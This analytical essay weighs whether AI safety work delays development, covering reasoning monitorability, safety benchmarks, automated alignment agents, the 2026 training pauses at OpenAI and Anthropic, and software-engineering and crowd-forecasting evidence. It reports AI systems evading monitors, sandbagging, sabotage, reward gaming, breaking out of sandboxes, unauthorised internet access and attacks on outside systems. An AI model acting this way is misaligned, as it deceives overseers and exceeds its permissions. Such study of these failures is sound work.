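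Keeping a model's reasoning readable could require much more computing if models can reason better without words. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that part of Astra uses a looped transformer. An ordinary reasoning model writes down each step and reads it back. A looped transformer passes its internal numbers through the same part of the network several times and writes nothing in between. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. A developer that gave up that saving would need 2 to 10 times as much computing for the same performance, far more than the 1% overhead for classifiers. Readable reasoning is also easier for competitors to copy.

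OpenAI staff replied that they had limited the use of loops so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Critics such as Kokotajlo worry more about the precedent, since other companies might go further.

Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI calling the change a "substantial decrease". OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

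OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the system that raised the flags relied on the model's reasoning, there could be fewer flags partly because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should also consider the limits of monitoring.

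Astra suggests that developers can't count on written reasoning to stay useful to overseers as performance improves, at least without working for it.

### When a safety score measures capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues question many of the tests that researchers use to show progress on safety. They combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a single score for general capability, then compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, do better on a safety test and present the gain in capability as progress on safety.

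Suppose a test measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model that knows more will usually do better, even if nobody has tried to make it honest. The improvement is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the model would lie when it had something to gain. Someone who counted it as a gain in safety would find a large negative tax, because they would be counting the same improvement as both safety and capability.

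This objection is strongest for comparisons between different models. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Astra is a more capable model, so the result can't show that its safety training didn't reduce its capability. The objection applies much less to tests of one model before and after a safety measure. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, truthfulness rose while mathematics got worse, so the gain in truthfulness can't have come from a general gain in ability. A before-and-after test would also be the best way to check a claim of negative tax.

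### AI agents as alignment researchers

Safety work may become faster if agents can do it. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an agent that reduces safety failures with little human help, in work that Anthropic supported. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a larger test.

The experiments covered ten model failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery of the user and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix it in a small open model. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted the result on a forum where the others could build on it. A separate monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts,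 such as training on the test questions.

The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed,

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

combined over three to five benchmarks by a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

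Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for methods, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. Model fees were about $4 per agent per hour, so five agents working for two days cost around $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time at $150 an hour. The agents had an advantage, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

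In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the agents optimised directly for the audit that produced the score, whereas Anthropic's own training has to address many problems that the audit doesn't cover.

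The study gives some support to the claim that a group of agents can speed up safety work. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on flattery, down from 23.3%. This is the most direct evidence that the agents gained from working together, but it comes from a single run of each version. The complete team's score differed by about as much between two of the study's comparisons, so the benefit of the forum is uncertain.

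These methods probably reduced capability, too. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the best methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Independence is doubtful because some of the methods used the same model, but a real alignment tax is still the most likely explanation.

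Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, though in most cases an agent had only repeated a run to get a luckier score. They did not test whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks. The most serious limit is that agents can only improve what somebody can measure. In a review of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe, so even a thousand agents working to improve the audit scores might not have found it.

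### Lower scores and later release dates

None of these experiments measures how much later a safe system would arrive. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal training halved a model's accuracy, but it took only ten minutes on eight chips. A test that a model must pass before release may take months but does not affect the model's scores. Benchmark results would not show any delay from OpenAI's current rules, which require Astra models to pass alignment tests before its own staff may use them and then restrict their use for an initial period.

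Computing overhead is easier to convert into a delay. Suppose a developer's computing power triples every year, and safety measures add the same percentage to the computing needed for everything it runs. An overhead of 1% puts the developer about three days behind, and an overhead of 23.7% about ten weeks. The real delay from classifiers should be shorter, because they run when customers use a model rather than while the company trains the next one.

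Finding and fixing a problem could take much longer. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Their five agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, or about 30 per agent. At half an hour of training per method, that is about 15 hours per agent. If each trial took three days, the same search would take about three months, even if the finished model scored the same on benchmarks.

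## Training pauses and delayed releases in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work on some of their strongest models for days or weeks, citing safety. These pauses are the closest anyone has come so far to directly observing safety work delay AI development, though the delays may be due as much to the companies leaving safety work too late.

### What stopped, and for how long

Most of the dates up to August come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Later dates come mainly from press reports of company statements. Several pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. An RL environment is a set of such tasks and the software that scores them.

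| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped or slipped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded part of an RL run after the model learned to game its rewards | Three days of training |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its RL environments | About a month |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features | Most teams had finished by early summer |
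| July to August | OpenAI | Paused RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Held back its largest planned RL run | Original start date unknown |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Paused outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for most RL environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | 11 days |
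| 28 September | OpenAI | Announced a delay to GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later |
| November to January | Anthropic | Postponed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

None of these was a complete stop. OpenAI wrote that its summer pause "did not halt all research". After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time, moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting.

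OpenAI paused training in September after a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. The company had restarted its largest run under stricter controls about three weeks earlier. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that during the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and that they found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these before it resumed training.

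OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

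Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

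Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. A postponed release makes customers wait, but it may have little effect on how soon a company builds its next model, because the company can keep using the unreleased one itself. A postponed training run is much more likely to slow development.

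### Whether safety work or its absence caused the delays

The simplest explanation is that safety requirements slowed these projects down. OpenAI had models to train and Anthropic had a pretraining run planned, and both waited to meet a higher standard. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's summer delays had a second cause besides the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model, both during development and before release, so they would have caused some delay even if OpenAI's agents had never attacked anyone. Anthropic's November delay shows this more clearly,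 because no incident preceded it.

The other explanation is that the companies lost time because they had done too little safety work earlier. Engineers can often build monitoring and isolation while training continues. If they start only after a break-in, training has to pause until they finish. According to Axios, Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training.

Some of OpenAI's own statements support this second explanation. Before the attack, its monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. Based on later tests, the company also says that the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the attack. If so, it had the safeguards it needed but hadn't applied them to the test. It also missed an easier chance to stop when it resumed the tests so soon after the outage in early July.

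However, OpenAI couldn't have left every safeguard on, because a test of how well a model can hack is useless if the model refuses to hack. Isolation and monitoring are compatible with such a test, but the claim about production safeguards doesn't separate their effects from the effect of refusals. Without knowing which safeguard would have stopped the agents, we can't tell how easily OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

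The September pause also fits the second explanation. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its systems, yet a configuration error let a model out, and OpenAI's own agents then found more weaknesses. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported others, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A more thorough repair in August might have made the September pause unnecessary. But every repair may leave some weaknesses, and better models may keep finding ones that earlier models missed.

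Anthropic's work on its RL environments is a more detailed example of prevention. In February its engineers noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments. By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

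To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly. The result makes the freeze look worthwhile, but the 80 environments were chosen for their faults, so faults were more concentrated than in the ordinary training mixture. The experiment doesn't show that the ordinary mixture would have caused a serious incident without the freeze.

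The freeze did not prevent problems at Anthropic either. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, after an outside evaluator's test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Anthropic admits that its security campaign had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The company had to pause despite having done a great deal of preventive work.

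Whether prevention saves time depends on how likely an incident is and how much it would delay the project. Suppose prevention adds $x$ days to a project and reduces the chance of an incident from $q$ to $q'$, and that an incident would cost $D$ days. Prevention is faster on average if

$$x < (q-q')D.$$

If an incident delays a developer by four weeks and prevention cuts its probability from 50% to 10%, the developer saves time as long as prevention adds less than about 11 days. For Anthropic's freeze, $x$ was probably well below a month, because the company froze changes to the environments rather than all training. The formula includes only the developer's own time. The damage to companies like Hugging Face is a separate reason for prevention, even when prevention is slower.

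The two explanations are compatible because they compare the same project with different alternatives. OpenAI was probably slower in August than it would have been with no safety requirements, and also slower than if it had met the same requirements in the spring. Kaplan's claim that safety is easier to design in than to add later is about the second comparison. The 2026 pauses partly support it, but they all happened at companies that train large single models, so they don't show that a network would have avoided the delays.

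### Records that could settle it

The companies probably have much of the information needed to separate the two effects. The most useful records would be their schedules from before each pause, the dates when someone first proposed each safeguard, and the engineers' estimates of how long it would take to build. If OpenAI's staff could have built the new isolation in the spring without interrupting training, most of the summer delay came from building it late. If the work would have taken the same researchers and computers away from training no matter when OpenAI did it, the requirement itself caused most of the delay.

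OpenAI's decision to review its workloads one at a time also created a rough natural experiment. Some teams presumably met the new standard already and could resume quickly. Their total time, including earlier security work, could be compared with that of teams that had to rebuild. The comparison would need to account for the possibility that the first group's work was easier to secure.

Outsiders now have much weaker evidence. It consists of a few decisions by two companies, described mostly by the companies themselves, with no comparable developer that carried on as before. Even the difference between the two companies is hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI was holding back training, while Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. That could reflect different risks,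 standards or commercial plans, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

The dates are hard to check too. As techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw its original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. There is some evidence against this. In its stock-market filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a pretraining delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Pretraining probably was delayed, but the filing doesn't show how much sooner the next model would otherwise have been ready.

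### How much capability a pause costs

Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, gives a sense of the scale. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. A two-week stop in all progress would therefore cost

$$15 \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

if the developer never made up any of the loss. OpenAI's summer and September pauses add up to 25 days, or about 1 point, and Anthropic's six weeks to about 1.7.

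These figures are too high for pauses that stopped only part of the work. If $f$ is the share of progress that depends on the paused work and $m$ is the share of the loss that the developer later makes up, a pause of $d$ days costs

$$15 \times \frac{d}{365} \times f(1-m).$$

If half of progress depended on the paused work and the developer later made up a third of the loss, the net loss from the two-week pause would be only 0.2 points. Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research is continuing at Anthropic and will offset some, but by no means all, of the six weeks.

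The index is too coarse to detect losses this small. A two-week delay would lower the year's gain from 15 points to about 14.4. Scores change only when a new model appears, and one unusually good or bad model could easily hide the difference. Much of the training for models released in September also took place before the pauses began. Neither a steady trend nor a dip in the index through 2026 would therefore establish whether the pauses slowed progress.

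According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR assessed Anthropic's pace more directly by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. Anthropic therefore sped up even though it froze its environments, moved engineers and paused some training that year. It might have sped up even more without these measures, but other factors evidently outweighed any slowdown they caused. At the faster pace, Anthropic now loses about as much progress in a six-week pause as it would have lost in a 12-week pause a year ago.

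A delay at one stage can also move the final date by more than its own length. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, based on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. The estimated delay to superintelligence was 37 days, because the wait applies again to each new AI model. For a 60-day wait, the estimated delay was 126 days, only about twice the length of a single wait, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how much AI contributes to research.

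A permanent overhead could matter more than any of the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. Under the earlier assumption that a developer's computing power triples every year, a 20% overhead on all of its computing would put it about two months behind. If the overhead applied to only a quarter of the computing, the delay would be about 16 days, slightly longer than the summer pause. Anthropic's progress with classifiers suggests that OpenAI may be able to reduce this overhead, but the two weeks lost to the pause cannot be recovered.

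Six weeks is also a large part of a typical lead. Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its rivals had no delays, it would lose nearly half its lead. OpenAI has also had delays, so Anthropic's actual loss relative to OpenAI is probably smaller.

### Pressure to move faster

In February 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will require as its models become more capable. Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to stop if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, even if other developers didn't. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, especially if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and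 risk reports, and moves towards outside review. Supporters of the change argue that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

They may be right about those requirements, but a company that won't commit to stopping while its rivals continue is behaving much as the race models predict. Anthropic did delay pretraining nine months later without the pledge, but it can now decide for itself how long to wait, and nobody can hold it to a promise if waiting becomes too expensive. The filing that disclosed the delay also warned investors that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

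Competition can also reduce testing without anyone deciding to. When Anthropic began producing RL environments faster than it could vet them, faulty ones got through even though the company hadn't relaxed its official standards. If the number of environments doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have half as much time for each environment. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms.

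Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November announcement. However, an index provider was adding them to its indexes, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic had also continued to release products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

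Anthropic has sometimes delayed a release for much longer. Amodei wrote in October that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to techtrenches.dev. Exame reports that employees of both companies have since told Axios that some of their unreleased models are harder to control and may never reach the public. Options under discussion include keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced a general halt. If they keep the models internal but still use them for research, they will release fewer models while development continues at nearly the same speed.

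## Case records from software engineering and human crowds

A few pauses at two companies are too little evidence to show whether preventing faults saves time. Kaplan relies on longer records from outside AI. In software engineering, he argues that preventing defects costs less than finding them by testing, and he cites IBM's experience as evidence. In finance, his company PredictWallStreet pooled the predictions of ordinary investors and, by its own account, beat the professionals.

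### The cost-to-fix curve

iQ Company calls the principles of software quality, above all defect prevention, the right foundation for AI safety. The usual argument for prevention is the cost-to-fix curve, which shows how much more a mistake costs to correct the later somebody notices it. One wrong sentence in the requirements, the description of what a program must do, can lead programmers to write hundreds of lines of wrong code. If they find the mistake early, they change the sentence. If they find it late, they have to redo the code, the tests and the manual.

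A common version of the curve comes from Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. A requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix at once costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. Suppose a team makes 100 such errors and a unit is one hour. Leaving them all for the testers costs 5,000 hours. If the team instead spends 500 hours reviewing the requirements and catches 60 of the errors, the total is

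$$500 + 60 \times 1 + 40 \times 50 = 2{,}560 \text{ hours},$$

or about half as much.

The saving depends on how steep the curve is. For some less critical defects at NASA, a fix took 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late. At those costs, leaving all 100 errors for the testers takes 150 hours, while the review brings the total to 632. In general, a review that costs $R$ hours and catches $n$ errors saves time only if

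$$R < n\,(c_{\text{late}} - c_{\text{early}}).$$

The right-hand side is 2,940 hours on Boehm's figures and 18 hours on NASA's.

A review finds defects early but doesn't prevent them. Preventing a defect saves the whole of $c_{\text{late}}$, because there is nothing to fix. Prevention can therefore be worthwhile even when the curve is flat, but only if it costs very little.

### Where the curve came from

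In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the evidence for the curve and found only nine sources based on real projects. Boehm's book used four of them, with data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, when many programmers still worked with punch cards. Nearly every later citation led back to Boehm. A 2004 report on NASA projects included a table of nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

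At a workshop, participants from IBM reported that on large projects a defect cost 117 times as much to fix after delivery as it did early on. This is IBM's best-known figure, but nobody can check it because the participants didn't provide the raw data. They had first-hand experience, so the figure may be right, but it is weak support for a general law.

Software engineers believe in the curve anyway. When Menzies and colleagues asked a small group of professional programmers about 11 rules of thumb, the programmers agreed most with the rule that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in production.

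The researchers then tested the effect on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, at 45 organisations in six countries. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded when each defect was introduced and removed. Fixing a defect in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort. The researchers measured effort by dividing all the time a team spent in a testing or review phase by the number of defects it removed there. This makes the result more convincing, because the method tends to exaggerate the effort of fixing defects found by slow tests and, if anything, should have made late fixes appear to take more effort.

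The result has limits that matter for Kaplan's claim. The typical project had six or seven people, lasted about two months or less and produced around 4,200 lines of code. Boehm himself had found a flatter curve for small projects, and building AGI would be a large one. The data also exclude the stage after delivery, where IBM reported its largest ratio.

All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a method from the institute that employed two of the researchers. It requires developers to review their own work and then have colleagues inspect it. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mostly adds better record-keeping and would not have eliminated a strong effect. But early checking might be one reason that few expensive defects survived until testing. Menzies and colleagues describe an older case that fits this explanation, a missile-defence system with a million lines of code. Late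 fixes on it cost only slightly more, and Boehm credited the engineers, who had removed the risks in the architecture early.

The study shows that nobody can assume a 50- or 100-fold saving, and Menzies and colleagues conclude that methods for removing defects sooner have no guaranteed return. But the study doesn't compare teams that prevent defects with teams that don't.

### Fast teams and stable software

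More recent evidence comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research group that surveys people who build software. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses answers that nearly 5,000 of them gave in June and July 2025. The report measures throughput by how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned fixes.

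DORA sorted the respondents into seven groups. The two best, with about 40% of respondents, combined high throughput with low instability, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth". That conclusion would support Kaplan's case, but it doesn't follow from these results.

Suppose a strong team releases 10 changes a week, of which 2% fail, and a weak team releases two, of which 8% fail. If both teams rush to double their output, the strong team's failure rate rises to 4% and the weak team's to 12%. Each team trades reliability for speed, but a survey comparing the two would show that the faster team is more reliable. Skill, money and good tools can make a team both faster and more reliable than others, even if rushing still raises its failure rate.

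DORA's other groups also don't fit neatly with the slogan that speed and stability go together. Another 15% of respondents were in stable teams that worked at a deliberate pace. The survey presents its "high impact, low cadence" group as a warning against speed without stability, but describes that group's throughput as low. The survey does support the more modest claim that many software teams are well below the safety-speed frontier and could improve on both.

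### What AI tools do to each

AI tools have recently been associated with more speed but less stability. In DORA's 2024 survey, according to Encore (2026), each 25% increase in AI adoption came with an estimated fall of 1.5% in throughput and 7.2% in stability. By 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report higher effectiveness but also more instability in the team's releases.

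These results are correlations in what people reported about their own work. Teams under pressure to release quickly may adopt more AI and also break more things, and statistical adjustment can't remove every such difference. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute*, a Romanian article, rightly points out that the researchers haven't shown that AI-written code directly causes more failures. The answers are from mid-2025 and predate many of the agents programmers now use. DORA (2026) is a guide to calculating the return on AI tools, not a new survey.

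One likely explanation is that programmers produce changes faster than anyone can check them. Google Cloud reports that testing and approval often become bottlenecks. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* cites two years of Faros AI data on about 22,000 developers. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams. The chance that a change caused an incident more than tripled, and the number of unreviewed changes rose by 31.3%. Other things changed during those two years, so AI may not have caused all of this. Anthropic had much the same problem with its RL environments.

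Even a small rise in the failure rate matters when output grows. InfoQ (2026) describes a sample calculation by DORA in which AI adoption raises the share of failed changes from 5% to 6%. If a team also doubles its releases from 100 to 200 a month, its monthly failures rise from 5 to 12.

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve before stability. He wrote in *DORA 2025* that AI tends to reduce stability where a team's foundations are weak. If he is right, better testing and review would let teams keep the speed without the failures. So far, DORA's surveys have found an improvement only in throughput.

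### Faults that nobody can patch

A software team can safely learn from failed releases because it can usually undo them. Gene Kim, who worked on DORA's early research, recalls in DORA's 2025 report that reliability seemed to require smaller and far more frequent releases. If a small change breaks a shopping site, the team restores the previous version. DORA counts quick recovery as part of good performance.

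Some AI failures can be corrected after release. For example, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if it gives bad medical advice. But the company can't recall stolen weights, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack it has already carried out. If a misaligned AGI took control away from people, they couldn't fix it in a later release.

This makes prevention more valuable for AGI than for ordinary software. When nobody can fix a fault later, it makes sense to devote a lot of resources to avoiding it, whatever the shape of Boehm's curve. This is a reason to accept a delay for the sake of safety, but it doesn't support Kaplan's other claim, that prevention gets the project finished sooner.

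Prevention also works best against familiar mistakes. Developers who use the Team Software Process check their work against a list of their own past errors. AI developers can do the same with faults they have encountered, such as tasks that reward cheating. No comparable list exists for the mistakes people might make in building the first AGI.

### PredictWallStreet's record

Kaplan's other record concerns performance. According to iQ Company's *About iQ*, the company launched PredictWallStreet in 2006 to show that the pooled knowledge of millions of retail investors could outperform elite professionals, and this "was proven in 2018" when PredictWallStreet powered a top-performing hedge fund. Elsewhere, iQ Company claims only that PredictWallStreet "contributed to" a top-10 performance that year. The company also says that a buyer acquired the business in 2020 and that the platform powered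 more than $2 billion of trades, though that total doesn't show whether the trades made money.

The company doesn't name the fund, give its return or say who ranked it, and there seems to be no independent report of the ranking. It also doesn't say how many funds were in the running, which makes a great difference. Suppose results were pure luck. In a field of 100 funds, any one of them would have a 10% chance of finishing in the top ten in a given year. PredictWallStreet began working with hedge funds in 2010, so by the end of 2018 a fund would have had nine chances, and the probability of at least one top-ten finish would be

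$$1 - 0.9^9 \approx 61\%.$$

In a field of 1,000 funds it would be about 9%. A top-ten year could therefore be impressive or close to meaningless.

Even real success in one period may not last. LeCompte's *Hedge Fund Breakdown?* summarises a 2017 paper that used 26 predictors from earlier research to pick promising hedge funds. The chosen funds beat a simple mixture of stocks and bonds before 2009 but did worse afterwards.

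PredictWallStreet (2013) gives a longer record of the forecasts themselves, covering 12,235 predictions between May 2007 and July 2013 of whether a share would close above or below its opening price that day. The company published them before the market opened and kept the trading rules it had set out in February 2008, so for most of the period it couldn't have chosen the rules with hindsight. Someone who divided their money equally among each day's forecasts, and sold any position that lost 2%, would have earned 11.7% a year, compared with 4.3% from buying and holding the S&P 500.

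The company says these figures leave out all trading costs, a serious omission for a strategy that buys and sells everything every day. A return of 11.7% a year is a gain of only 0.044% a day over about 252 trading days. If there were forecasts on nearly every trading day, a cost of 0.027% a day would have reduced the return to that of the index. Getting a price one cent worse on a $20 share costs 0.05%, more than the average daily gain.

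The forecasts may still have contained useful information. Their results had almost no correlation with the market, and a hedge fund with low trading costs could have used them as one signal among many. But the record compares them with an index, not with the best professionals, and it ends five years before the success cited as proof that the method works.

### Why averaging works

The idea behind PredictWallStreet is sound. When many people guess, some guess too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels out. The best-known illustration is a contest in Plymouth to guess the weight of an ox, where the crowd's collective guess came within about ten pounds.

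Suppose $n$ people each make an estimate with error variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The errors average zero over many questions. The variance of their sum consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$, so 100 people reduce the typical error to a tenth. If the errors are correlated, adding people shrinks only the second term, and the typical error never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$.

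The following table shows the typical error of the mean, in pounds, when each guess alone is typically off by 100 pounds.

| Number of estimates | Independent errors | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 32 | 44 | 80 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 32 | 77 |

With a correlation of 0.6, a million estimates are worth less than two independent ones.

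Averaging also can't supply knowledge that nobody in the crowd has. The contestants in Plymouth included farmers and butchers. Novus' *The Madness of the Masses and Wisdom of the Crowd* suggests that Wall Street traders who had never visited the countryside would have been much further off.

### Copies of a model and crowds of people

Copies of one AI model are likely to make highly correlated errors. They have the same weights and learned from the same text, so if the model is wrong about how heavy oxen are, every copy is wrong in the same direction. Their answers differ mainly because the software chooses words partly at random. People differ much more in their training and experience, although they can share errors too, as investors do when they all read the same alarming news.

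Suppose a model's guesses are typically off by 50 pounds and a person's by 100, and that errors have a correlation of 0.6 between copies of the model and 0.1 between people. These correlations are invented. Averaging more copies never brings the typical error below about 39 pounds, which the average of 18 people matches. Averaging a hundred people reduces it to 33 pounds. But if the model is typically off by 25 pounds, a single copy is more accurate than the average of any number of these people. A diverse crowd can match a better forecaster only if the gap in individual accuracy is small enough.

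Kaplan's network of many people and many different agents therefore has an advantage over a thousand copies of one model. He could further reduce the correlation between errors by using models from several companies, though these learn from much of the same text. The arithmetic also applies only to answers that can be averaged, such as guesses about a share price, and not to designs for an AI system.

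### A score by the end of the day

PredictWallStreet processed its users' opinions with proprietary algorithms rather than simply averaging them, and research on a similar website shows why that might help. Hill and Ready-Campbell (2011) studied stock picks from Motley Fool CAPS, where members of the public predict how shares will do. They found that the crowd did better when people who had been accurate in the past were given more weight than when everyone counted equally.

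Weighting people this way requires a record of who was right, and a daily stock forecast provides one by the evening. Even so, it takes patience. To tell a forecaster who is right 52% of the time from someone tossing a coin, with the usual margin of two standard errors, takes about

$$\left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.02}\right)^2 = 2{,}500$$

forecasts, or ten years at one per trading day. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs only 400.

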